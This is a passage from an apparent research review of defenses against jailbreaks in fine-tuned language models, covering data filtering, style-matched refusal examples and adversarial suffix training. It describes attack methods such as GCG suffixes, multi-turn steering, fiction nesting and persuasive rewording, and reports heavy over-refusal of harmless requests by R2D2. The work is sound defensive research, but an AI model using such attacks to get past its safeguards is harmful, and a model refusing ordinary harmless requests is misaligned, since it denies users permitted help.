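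The abstract reports that SafeTulu reduces GCG's success rate "by up to 22%". This is the relative reduction for Qwen, from 47.67% to 37.00%, or 10.7 percentage points. The figure leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest relative reduction (40%), but GCG rarely succeeded against that model to begin with.

SafeTulu had the lowest ASR in every row. Its advantage over the other filters was clearest for Qwen and Llama 3.2. For Olmo, it beat the judge by five points, but each figure has a standard error of more than two points. For Llama 3.1 8B, random deletion alone lowered the ASR by two points.

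The results do not show how much damage SafeTulu prevented, because the researchers give no ASR for the models before fine-tuning. Tulu 3 also contains safety training, so fine-tuning on it could strengthen a model's refusals as well as weaken them. If the starting models refused little, SafeTulu may simply have taught refusal better than the full dataset did.

The researchers also tested ActorBreaker, an attack that uses no suffix and leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns of ordinary conversation. SafeTulu lowered the attack's success rate by 6.7 points for Qwen and by three to four points for the other models, but 36% to 43% of the attacks still succeeded. The result for Qwen is uncertain because the success rate with unfiltered data has a standard error of 4.4 points.

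All six authors are affiliated with DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, so they have a commercial interest in showing that filtering works. They released SafeTulu and a tool for making other versions of it, so the results should be easy to check, but no independent test appears to have been published yet.

### A language model as the judge

Many developers would filter data by asking a language model to rate each example for harm. Reddy and colleagues had Qwen 3 8B score every prompt and response from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then deleted the worst 20%. The scoring guide came from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), who had used a safety classifier to filter text for pretraining, the first stage of training. Pratyush Maini also co-wrote the SafeTulu paper.

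This guide measures whether a text is suitable for a general audience. Mild profanity scores 1, and financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2. Neither has much to do with refusal, and a harmless numbered list would score 0.

The judge's deletions also seem to have been mostly random. When examples tied at the cutoff score, the researchers chose randomly which ones to delete. The judge deleted between 15.4% and 15.7% of the examples in each of seven subsets of Tulu 3, covering math, code, tables and science. The researchers see the nearly equal rates for math as a sign that the judge looks only at surface content. A simpler explanation is that almost all of these examples scored 0 and the random choice removed the same proportion from each subset. If so, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and around three quarters of the judge's deletions were random.

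That would explain why the judge's results were close to those of random deletion. It also fits the results of another test, in which the researchers deleted different amounts of data before training Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives GCG's success rate.

| Share deleted | Language-model judge | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
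| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

At 5% and 10%, the judge came within 1.3 points of SimpleLoRIF, a gap smaller than the standard errors. The test shows that gradients can rank examples that all look harmless to a judge with this guide. A judge with a guide written to detect compliance might do better.

### Capability and over-refusal

Training the two Llama models and Olmo on SafeTulu instead of all of Tulu 3 did not lower their scores by more than one point on any of six tests of general knowledge, instruction following, math, coding and medicine. The largest gain was 2.3 points, on a general knowledge test for Llama 3.1 8B.

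Qwen improved on all six tests, and its score for following instructions rose from 37.2% to 46.1%. The filter probably caused little of this improvement, because random deletion raised the same score to 45.2%. The standard error for the unfiltered data was also unusually large, at 7.4 points, so at least one training run on that data probably went badly. Qwen's scores with SafeTulu were mostly within two points of its scores with random deletion, some higher and some lower.

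SafeTulu lowered the ASR without making the models refuse more of everything. On ORBench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate changed from 65.3% to 65.1% for Qwen, fell by a few points for both Llama models and rose by 1.6 points for Olmo. The rates were still high after training on SafeTulu, with all four models refusing between about half and two thirds of the requests.

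### What the filter deleted

SimpleLoRIF deleted very different shares of the subsets that make up Tulu 3.

| Subset | Contents | Deleted by SimpleLoRIF | Deleted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Safety training | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| WildJailbreak | Safety training | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| No Robots | General instructions | 31.9% | 20.2% |
| OpenMath GSM8K | Math word problems | 19.4% | 15.6% |
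| CodeAlpaca | Coding tasks | 17.3% | 15.5% |
| NuminaMath | Math solved with the help of Python code | 7.9% | 15.4% |

The highest rates in this table are for data meant to make models safer. One deleted example is a request for illegal material followed by a short refusal. A gradient depends on the prompt as well as the response, so a refusal's gradient may resemble those of the harmful answers in the reference set because the requests are similar. Subtracting similarity to refusals, as He and colleagues did, would correct for this. Deleting 40% of the data may have undone SimpleLoRIF's gains because it removed too much of the safety training. The researchers could test this by exempting the safety subsets from deletion.

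To find out what else the deleted examples had in common, Reddy and colleagues compared the words in deleted and retained examples within each subset. They highlight three types of harmless text:

- Tool-execution failures are NuminaMath solutions in which the Python code produces an error and the model then tries again. SimpleLoRIF deleted these at 1.71 times the rate for the subset.
- Narrative arithmetic carries quantities through a story in prose, such as a word problem about the age of a tree. The filter tended to keep problems that set up equations instead.
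- Direct coding answers respond to requests such as "write a Python function". In one subset, the filter deleted these at 1.74 times the usual rate.

These ratios correspond to modest deletion rates. The filter deleted only 7.9% of NuminaMath, so 1.71 times that rate is about 13%, which is below the 20% average for the whole dataset. SafeTulu therefore still contains most of the tool-execution failures. The deletion rate for direct coding answers was about 16%. In CodeAlpaca, by contrast, the filter deleted general discussions of software design more often and answers with working code slightly less often.

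Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may reinforce a habit of complying immediately, much as He and colleagues had proposed for lists. However, they stress that the patterns they found are only suggestive. They propose deleting just the examples with Python errors and retraining, but have not done so, so there is no evidence yet that tool-execution failures weaken refusal.

The comparison is not very informative about numbered lists, the harmless feature with the best evidence behind it. It counts single words and pairs of words, so it could easily miss a format made of numerals and line breaks, though one deleted CodeAlpaca example asks for "a detailed, sequential guide". The contrast with the earlier filters is clearer for length. The examples that LARF ranked most dangerous for Llama 3.1 were much longer than average, while in six of the 11 largest subsets, those that SimpleLoRIF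 deleted were at least 20% shorter than the ones it kept. Both filters lowered the ASR despite this difference, so neither can have found all the damaging examples.

SimpleLoRIF also had an easier task with Tulu 3 than it would have had with Zhao and colleagues' Structure dataset, because Tulu 3 combines many styles and a filter can lower the share of a harmful one. Gradients can miss some harmless data that weakens refusal. Wang and colleagues found that the overall weight changes from such data had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with those from openly harmful training, barely above the 0.11 for ordinary data.

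### Why suffixes still work after filtering

The filter chose its examples with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, yet it also helped Llama and Olmo. Transfer was better than in the insecure-code test, where results changed sharply with the model. Reddy and colleagues suggest that general similarity to harmful answers is a signal that different models share, and that it is simpler than the link between insecure code and unrelated harmful behavior.

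GCG still succeeded on at least 30% of requests in the three small models. It attacks the finished model, so it can use any feature the model has learned, including those from pretraining, which SafeTulu does not change. Zhao and colleagues' list suffix worked on Llama 2 without any further fine-tuning. Models trained on SafeTulu follow formatting instructions about as well as before, as developers would want, but a suffix can exploit that ability. Filtering can make refusal harder to override, but it cannot remove every harmless feature that might override it.

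GCG's success rate depended far more on the model than on the filter. When both models were trained on the same unfiltered data, GCG succeeded 38.0% of the time against Llama 3.2 1B and 11.7% against Llama 3.1 8B. That gap is more than three times as large as SafeTulu's effect on the smaller model. ActorBreaker succeeded about as often against the larger model (41.7%) as against the smaller one (42.7%).

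## Adding or rewriting examples instead of removing them

Filters are little help to a developer who wants to keep the feature that weakens refusal. A law firm that fine-tunes a model to write in its house style, for instance, needs that style in every example. It can keep those examples and add others that break the link between the style and compliance, such as harmful requests in the same style paired with refusals.

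*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeStyle, a defense that adds only 50 refusal examples to the fine-tuning data. In tests on three models with eight datasets each, the fine-tuned model answered a smaller share of harmful requests than the original model in all 24 combinations.

### Plain safety examples

Researchers mixed refusals into fine-tuning data before anyone matched the style of the refusals to that data. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), found that a small set of safety examples made open models much safer, but too many could make them overly cautious. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), their results show that mixing in about 5% refusal pairs is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*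 (2024) reports that models trained with this method gave more harmful answers when there were fewer safety examples.

A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model rarely has the data that the vendor used for safety training. As a substitute, *GR-SAP* (2026) proposes that the developer have the model answer a set of queries and mix those answers into the fine-tuning data. Neither this method nor mixing in the vendor's data takes the style of the fine-tuning data into account.

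### How a style becomes a cue to comply

A style can weaken refusal even without fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven test sets and had GPT-4o reduce each one to its harmful core by removing phrases such as "create a list of". Of 36 chat models, 32 had a higher ASR on the full requests than on the cores. In a second test, the researchers added six styles to the same 50 cores. On average, asking for a list raised the ASR by 1.5 points, and asking for Shakespearean English raised it by 28.7. Part of the gap in the first test may arise because a bare core is hardly a request, but that can't explain the large differences between styles in the second.

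To find out what fine-tuning adds, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on versions of 1,000 harmless requests that asked for lists, asked for poems, or had no style phrase. The topics stayed the same, so differences between the models come from the style. The attack success rate (ASR) rose most when the harmful test requests asked for the same style as the training data. Training on lists also raised the ASR most for harmful requests in other styles. Mixing in training requests without a style phrase reduced the effect.

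After training on lists, harmful requests that asked for a list in different words still had a much higher ASR, so the model had learned more than a fixed phrase. "Create", a phrase with no particular style, had a much weaker effect.

These results may also explain why Zhao and colleagues' verse dataset looked almost harmless. They tested their fine-tuned models on ordinary harmful requests, while Xiao and colleagues tested harmful requests for poems. Llama 3.1's ASR on those poem requests rose by 39.4 points after training on 10,000 poem examples. A dataset that seems safe when models are tested on plain requests may therefore be unsafe when they are asked for text in its style.

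### What the model can no longer infer

Suppose a developer has 10,000 harmless requests for lists, each with a numbered answer, and adds 50 refusals of harmful requests. The table shows what the training data then contains.

| Refusals added | List requests that get an answer | Harmful list requests that get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 of 10,000 | No examples |
| 50, requests in ordinary prose | 10,000 of 10,000 | No examples |
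| 50, requests for lists | 10,000 of 10,050 | 0 of 50 |

In the first two rows, a model that always answers list requests fits every list example perfectly. If someone later makes a harmful request for a list, the model's habit of answering list requests conflicts with its habit of refusing harmful ones, and the data doesn't determine which it should follow. In the third row, always answering fails on 50 examples. Those 50 have the same format as the other 10,000, so the model has to use the content of the request to tell them apart.

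The format of the refusal may matter too. He and colleagues suspected that the opening "1." caused much of the damage. If some refusals also begin with "1. I can't help with this", the numeral no longer signals that an answer will follow. Xiao and colleagues describe adding style phrases to the harmful requests but do not say whether the refusals also follow the style.

One likely reason that 50 examples can counteract 10,000 is that an example pushes harder on the model when the model gets it wrong. With the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If the model starts a refusal with probability 0.99, the push is 0.01. If the harmless lists lower that probability to 0.5, the push grows to 0.5, 50 times as strong. The refusals therefore have little effect while the model still refuses reliably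 and a large effect once it becomes less likely to refuse.

### Testing SafeStyle

Xiao and colleagues took their refusals from Bianchi and colleagues, who had turned questions from a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers into instructions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the refusals. Xiao and colleagues rewrote the requests in the style of the fine-tuning data. They settled on 50 examples per 10,000 because more refusals lowered the attack success rate further but made the model worse at the style.

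They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on 10,000 examples in each of six styles. GPT-4o then judged the models' responses to the 2,134 harmful requests, rewritten to ask for the same style. The researchers compared SafeStyle with training without a defense and with five other defenses:

- The plain refusals from Bianchi and colleagues.
- Refusals paraphrased to resemble the fine-tuning data.
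- A system prompt about safety, present only when the model is in use.
- Freezing the layers most relevant to safety.
- Constrained training, which limits how far fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a response.

The table gives the change in ASR from the original Llama 3.1 model, in percentage points.

| Style | No defense | Plain refusals | Constrained training | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
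| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | +0.5 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| News | +34.2 | +4.5 | −1.0 | −8.2 |
| Legal | +56.7 | +9.6 | −6.5 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean | +13.2 | −6.9 | +0.2 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | +0.2 | −8.4 |

On lists, plain refusals protected Llama almost as well as SafeStyle did, but on poems they left much of the damage in place. Paraphrased refusals did worse there than plain ones, with an increase of 22.4 points, so a loose resemblance to the fine-tuning data was not enough. The large fall for Shakespearean English shows that the added examples also repaired a weakness in the original model.

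Xiao and colleagues write that only SafeStyle fully maintained safety, which is strictly true, but constrained training came close. On poems, it kept the increase in ASR to 0.6 points or less in all three models. Its one bad failure was Gemma on Shakespearean English, where ASR rose by 26.7 points, compared with 16.0 without a defense. Constrained training also tended to make the models worse at the styles they were meant to learn.

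The researchers measured usefulness by win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred a model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. Fine-tuning Qwen on legal style raised its win rate by 29.1 points without a defense, 29.7 points with SafeStyle, and 11.5 points with constrained training. Across the 18 combinations of model and style, SafeStyle gave a smaller gain than training without a defense in nine and a larger gain in the other nine. On average, its gain was about half a point smaller, and the largest shortfall was 5.6 points, for Qwen on Shakespearean English.

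The advantage of matching styles was smaller on ordinary mixed data. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on the full Dolly and Alpaca datasets, using new GPT-4o answers for Alpaca, and tested them on the original harmful requests. Without a defense, training on Dolly raised the ASR by 29.5 to 41.6 points. With plain refusals, the ASR was one to five points below that of the original models, and with SafeStyle it was lower still, by less than one point in each case. On Alpaca, SafeStyle's advantage over plain refusals was one to six points.

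None of these tests included GCG or another attack that searches for a suffix, so they do not show whether SafeStyle would stop one. The six style datasets also differ from typical house-style data, because every request in them explicitly asks for the style. In the law firm's data, the requests might be ordinary client questions, with the style only in the answers, as in Zhao and colleagues' list dataset. On mixed data, SafeStyle uses GPT-4o to extract style phrases from the requests, and these requests would contain few. A developer could write the refusals in the house style instead, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this.

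### Deleting examples by their properties

Matching refusals to a feature requires knowing which feature matters. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Misalignment*, searched for such features by measuring properties of whole datasets. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on six datasets, two of which paired harmful requests with harmful answers. They then attacked each model on 80 harmful requests with GCG and two related methods, AutoPrompt and PEZ. The table gives the average ASR over the three attacks and two properties of the datasets' responses. Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

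| Fine-tuning data | Average ASR | Response length (tokens) | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | – | – |
| Engineering | 20.0% | 65 | 0.84 |
| Alpaca | 20.4% | 56 | 0.85 |
| Legal | 21.7% | 46 | 0.88 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.7% | 105 | 0.76 |
| Harmful set from LLM-LAT | 42.5% | 123 | 0.67 |
| Harmful set from Gray Swan | 61.7% | 374 | 0.64 |

The researchers compared 13 properties with the ASR using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree. Six correlations were statistically significant. Longer responses and more toxic text in a dataset correlated with a higher ASR (0.71 for response length), while more varied responses correlated with a lower ASR (−0.71).

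Most of this pattern comes from the two harmful datasets, which have the longest responses and the highest ASRs. Their harmful content is an obvious alternative cause of those ASRs. Among the four harmless datasets, length and ASR show no clear relationship, since the legal data has the shortest responses and ties for the highest ASR. Length and lexical diversity also amount to one finding, because they rank the six datasets in exactly opposite order, as expected when longer texts repeat more words.

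The significance tests also overstate the evidence. The p-value of 0.0009 for response length matches a test on 18 data points, one for each combination of dataset and attack. But there are only six datasets, each with one average length, and the same correlation across six independent points would have a p-value of about 0.11.

The researchers also tried changing the data, because an intervention can provide better evidence than a correlation. They took the cybersecurity and Gray Swan data, deleted the 20% of rows that scored worst on one of the six properties, fine-tuned the model again and attacked it with PEZ. They did not rewrite any examples. They reported the results as relative reductions, which look larger than the changes in percentage points.

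| Dataset | Property used to choose rows | ASR before | ASR after | Relative fall | Requests out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Any of the six | 22.50% | 21.25% | 5.56% | 1 |
| Gray Swan | Question sentiment | 58.75% | 50.00% | 14.89% | 7 |
| Gray Swan | Response length | 58.75% | 53.75% | 8.51% | 4 |
| Gray Swan | Question toxicity | 58.75% | 55.00% | 6.38% | 3 |
| Gray Swan | Response toxicity or diversity | 58.75% | 57.50% | 2.13% | 1 |
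| Gray Swan | Question diversity | 58.75% | 58.75% | 0% | 0 |

The 5.56% fall on cybersecurity data is a single request. All six deletions produced the same fall, which the researchers attribute to the properties having a similar effect in that field. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning on this dataset had raised PEZ's success only from 17 requests to 18, so the deletions had almost nothing to undo.

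On the Gray Swan data, the drop of seven answered requests for question sentiment might be real, but an ASR near 55% measured on 80 requests has a standard error of about 5.6 points. The researchers don't describe a comparison with deleting a random 20% of the data, which can lower the ASR on its own, and they call the findings preliminary. Even if the effect is real, the model still answered half the requests, and the dataset was openly harmful.

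The published version of the paper, *Accidental Vulnerability* (2026), replaces the deletion experiment with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a property's effect on the ASR passes through changes in the model's hidden states. The analysis uses the same six datasets, so it can't separate a property such as toxicity from everything else that distinguishes harmful data from harmless data. The paper also cites a direct effect of response toxicity, estimated at 0.84, but its p-value is 0.588.

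Pandey and colleagues' tests without attacks suggest that harmless data did little damage that needed explaining. On 400 harmful requests, the original model had an ASR of 17.0%, and the models trained on harmless data had between 17.0% and 17.75%. One reason may be that they updated the model through a small set of added weights and stopped training once the loss reached 1.3. Xiao and colleagues found much larger effects in the same model, and their evidence about the cause is stronger because they varied the style while keeping the topics fixed.

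### The supply of new styles

Fine-tuning raises the attack success rate (ASR) most for harmful requests written in the styles of the fine-tuning data. A developer can inspect that data and focus on those styles instead of trying to cover the endless styles a harmful request could take. For mixed datasets, SafeStyle picks ten word pairs at random from the extracted style phrases, favoring common ones, and has GPT-4o work some of them into each of the 50 safety examples.

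Xiao and colleagues also tested whether SafeStyle protects against styles outside the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on legal or news style and measured the average ASR over six styles. With legal style, the average rose by 56.3 points without a defense and fell by 1.5 points with SafeStyle. Plain refusals lowered it by 0.9 points, so matching the style contributed little here. The average appears to include the training style, so it is an imperfect test of unseen styles.

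The news results are harder to interpret. Without a defense, the average ASR over six styles rose by only 1.6 points, although it rose by 34.2 points on news requests alone in the main experiment. Both figures can be right only if the ASR on the other five styles fell by about five points on average. That would be surprising, because the researchers found in an earlier experiment that harmless fine-tuning raised the ASR across all the styles they tested.

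The reply to the objection is weakest for features that the developer did not introduce. The 32 models that complied more with styled requests already did so before any further fine-tuning. Some of Zhao and colleagues' suffixes also jailbroke a model without producing a style that anyone could name, so a developer would not know what to write refusals for. One attempt to get around this problem is consistency training, which trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the original.

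Some harmless regularities are not styles. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes training data in which every example is appropriate in its own setting but teaches behavior that is wrong in another. Fine-tuning on such data raised the rate of misaligned responses on questions of gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. Refusals matched to a phrase such as "create a list" would not obviously help with this problem.

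### Over-refusal

Adding refusals can cause over-refusal, and Xiao and colleagues report no test for it. Their win rates would fall if a model refused many ordinary instructions, but they are a poor measure of how often it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. With 50 refusals among 10,000 examples, the risk is probably small, though in other experiments it grew as the share of safety data rose.

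*DataRx* (2026) reports tests on three models fine-tuned on math problems mixed with different amounts of safety data. Lower ASRs generally came with more over-refusal. Adding safety data sometimes raised the ASR, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of harm. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers increased the number of refusals in the training data without adding general data. The share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, though the size of that increase is uncertain because it was measured on only 34 requests.

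Refusal examples may not be the only cause of over-refusal. The 2024 paper *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* compares Bianchi and colleagues' method with another way of training for safety, and over-refusal rose under both as the models became safer. The paper concludes that refusal examples are not the cause. The comparison shows that over-refusal can arise without them, but it does not show that adding them is risk-free.

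Developers can also add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and pair them with helpful answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this by mixing refusals of difficult jailbreak prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the refusal rate fell from 74–84% to 30–51% on jailbreak-like harmless prompts and from 32–36% to 14–17% on plain harmless prompts. The attack success rate on one set of jailbreaks rose from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version of the training and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another.

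In the list example, a developer could likewise add 50 answered requests for lists that only sound harmful, such as ways to kill weeds, to the 50 refused requests for harmful lists. The model then could not rely on the list format as a sign to comply or on the word "kill" as a sign to refuse. Nobody appears to have tested this combination with SafeStyle.

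## Training on optimized suffixes and its transfer to new attacks

SafeStyle and similar methods teach a model to refuse harmful requests written by people or language models, and these look very different from requests with GCG suffixes. In adversarial training, developers train the model on prompts with such suffixes and keep running the attack as the model changes. Models trained this way resist GCG very well and most other suffix searches fairly well. Attacks that reword the request often still succeed, and some of the trained models refuse many harmless requests.

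### A search inside a training loop

Adversarial training consists of one optimization problem inside another. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the inner problem as a search for the suffix s that makes a harmful answer to request x most probable:

s* = argmin over s of −log p(harmful answer | x + s)

Here p is the probability under the model's current weights. The outer problem changes the weights to make a refusal of the same prompt more probable, by minimizing the average over many requests of

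−log p(refusal | x + s*)

The outer problem also includes a term that trains the model on ordinary instructions, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything.

The search has to run repeatedly because each update changes the model. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a plain request with probability 0.01, and a suffix raises this to 0.6. A few updates on that prompt might push the probability back to 0.01, but a different suffix might still reach 0.6, and only a new search against the updated model would find it. *MixAT* (2025), which proposes a way to train on two kinds of attack at once, compares generating all adversarial prompts in advance, against the original model, with its usual method of generating them throughout training. Generating the prompts in advance raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered under at least one of the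 tested attacks from 12.5% to 25% for Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, and from 25% to 52.5% for Llama 3 8B.

Searching this often with GCG takes a lot of compute. According to *HarmBench* (2024), finding one suffix for a model with seven billion parameters takes about 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

### R2D2 and its pool of suffixes

The paper that introduced the HarmBench test suite compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defenses. It also introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a form of adversarial training that reuses the suffixes it optimizes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* had reported negative results with a simpler form of adversarial training the year before.

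R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts, each paired with the answer that GCG tries to elicit. In each round, it draws eight prompts at random, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The full run has 500 updates.

These settings require 4,000 adversarial prompts in total. At 20 minutes each, finding them from scratch would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, whereas R2D2 took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. But each place in the pool receives only about 111 GCG steps on average over the whole run, while an attacker typically spends 500 steps on one suffix. The model therefore trains on weaker suffixes than attackers will use against it.

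The loss has three terms:

- The away loss, −log(1 − p(target)), penalizes the model for giving the answer that GCG was aiming for.
- The toward loss, −log p(refusal), rewards it for giving one fixed refusal instead.
- The third term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations.

If the model gives the target answer with probability 0.9, the away loss is 2.3. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is only 0.01, so this term has almost no effect once the attack has stopped working. The toward loss continues to change the model until it gives the fixed refusal almost every time.

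R2D2 was applied to the base version of Mistral 7B with the recipe used for Zephyr 7B. Zephyr comes from the same base model, so it is the natural comparison. The table gives the ASR on HarmBench's text requests.

| Attack | How it works | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search, new suffix for each request | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG, transferred | Suffixes found on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
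| AutoPrompt | Older gradient search | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| PEZ | Gradient search through embeddings | 62.5% | 2.9% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves readable jailbreak prompts | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| PAP | Rewords requests to be persuasive | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | Language model revises the prompt after each try | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | Like PAIR, with several lines of revision at once | 66.5% | 60.8% |

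R2D2 nearly eliminated the success of attacks that search for strings of tokens, including those it had not trained on. For comparison, GCG succeeded on 32.5% of requests against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust models in the study. R2D2 barely affected the success of TAP, which succeeded on only 9.3% of requests against the same Llama model. The researchers concluded that protecting a model against many attacks may require training on several different ones.

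R2D2's protection also depended on the kind of request. Some HarmBench requests come with a passage of background text, such as a profile of the person a message should persuade. GCG never succeeded against R2D2 on the standard requests, which have no such passage, but it succeeded on 21.0% of those with background text. Without any attack, the model answered 48.0% of the requests with background text, so it had not learned to refuse them reliably.

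GCG could not find suffixes that made the target answer probable for R2D2. There might be no such suffixes, or training might have made the model's gradients a poor guide to them. The other token searches in the table also use gradients, so they could fail for the same reason. A search without gradients would better test whether such suffixes exist.

### A second test of R2D2

*MixAT* retested the published R2D2 model on 40 of HarmBench's requests. GCG again failed. PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests and TAP on 15.0%, far below the original figures, while PAP succeeded on 65.0% and human jailbreaks on 45.0%, far above them. The two studies used different selections of requests and probably different attack settings. Neither study alone shows which rewording attack R2D2 resists least, but in both, at least one such attack succeeded on more than 60% of requests.

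The second test also found that R2D2 failed to answer many harmless requests, a problem the first test had missed. HarmBench reported that R2D2 largely preserved general performance, scoring 6.0 on the conversation test MT-Bench, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model. In the second test, R2D2 answered only 33.6% of the 250 requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, while Zephyr answered 98.8%. On 40 simple harmless questions phrased like HarmBench's harmful ones, R2D2 answered 30.0% and Zephyr answered all of them.

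A model that refuses two thirds of such harmless requests will also refuse many jailbreaks, whatever their form. Some of R2D2's resistance to attacks it did not train on may therefore come from over-refusal. The fixed refusal might contribute to the over-refusal, since it is easy to learn to give the same reply to anything that sounds dangerous.

### Training on short suffixes against long ones

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take more time and memory to find. Fu and colleagues asked whether a model that trains on short suffixes can resist long ones. They began with a theoretical model much simpler than a language model, a single layer of attention that learns to solve regression problems from examples in its input. An attacker adds corrupted examples at the end of the input, and training teaches the model to cope with them. Fu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error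 that remains after training. For an input of fixed size, the part of the limit that depends on the attack is proportional to

M_test² ÷ M_train⁴ = (√M_test ÷ M_train)⁴

where M_test is the number of corrupted examples in the attack and M_train is the number during training. If the attack becomes four times as long, the training examples need to become only twice as long to keep this term the same. For example, training on 20 tokens against an attack of 120 gives the same ratio, about 0.55, as training on 10 against 30.

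This result is about regression, so the researchers tested the idea on five chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model on GCG suffixes of a fixed length between 5 and 50 tokens, then attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens on 100 harmful requests. In all five models, GCG's success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with √M_test ÷ M_train, where M_test and M_train are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training.

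A positive correlation is not surprising, because the ratio rises with the length of the attack and falls with the length of the training suffixes. Many other formulas would do the same. The result is good evidence that training on short suffixes helps against longer ones, but weak evidence for the square root in particular. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the ASR of all the suffix attacks by at least 30% at every length up to 120 tokens. For Vicuna 7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

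Fu and colleagues also tested four suffix searches absent from training. AmpleGCG, a language model that learns to write suffixes like GCG's, almost always failed, as did a search for readable suffixes called AutoDAN, which is different from the AutoDAN in HarmBench. BEAST, which builds suffixes from likely next tokens, and another search called GCQ were harder to stop. For Llama 3, their success rates did not depend clearly on the ratio, and the researchers report only that training kept them at or below 50%. The protection did extend to BEAST, which does not use gradients, but less reliably.

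Two further attacks used no suffix. PAIR rewords the request, and DeepInception hides it inside layers of fiction. The table gives the ASR after training on GCG suffixes of three lengths.

| Attack | Model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna 7B | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR | Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception | Vicuna 7B | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
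| DeepInception | Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on meaningless strings completely stopped DeepInception, but PAIR still succeeded about half the time against Vicuna, and longer training suffixes did not help. Fu and colleagues suggest that attacks with and without suffixes may work through different mechanisms. The difference might also arise because PAIR adjusts its prompts to the model it is attacking, while DeepInception uses a fixed template. HarmBench's results are evidence against this explanation, because TAP prompts transferred from another model, with no adjustment to R2D2, still succeeded on 54.3% of requests.

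The study does not show how much of this protection comes from over-refusal, because the researchers measured usefulness only by win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions. The trained models' win rates stayed near or above 50%, but were lower than before training.

### Training on several kinds of attack

Training on paraphrases and training on suffixes protect against different sets of attacks. *MixAT* compared the two and also combined paraphrases with a search that takes less compute. Its method starts from a persuasive paraphrase of a harmful request in half of the training batches and from the plain request in the rest. It then strengthens the prompt as an attack by shifting its embeddings directly, a technique also used in training on internal states. The loss has the same three parts as R2D2's.

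The table gives the ASR for versions of Zephyr 7B on the same 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last row gives the share of harmless XSTest requests that each model answered, where higher is better.

| Test | No defense | R2D2 (suffixes) | Paraphrases only | MixAT | MixAT plus GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 87.5% | 65.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TAP | 85.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
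| PAIR | 97.5% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| AutoDAN | 90.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 85.0% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | 100.0% | 45.0% | 57.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| At least one attack | 100.0% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| XSTest requests answered | 98.8% | 33.6% | 94.0% | 74.0% | 56.4% |

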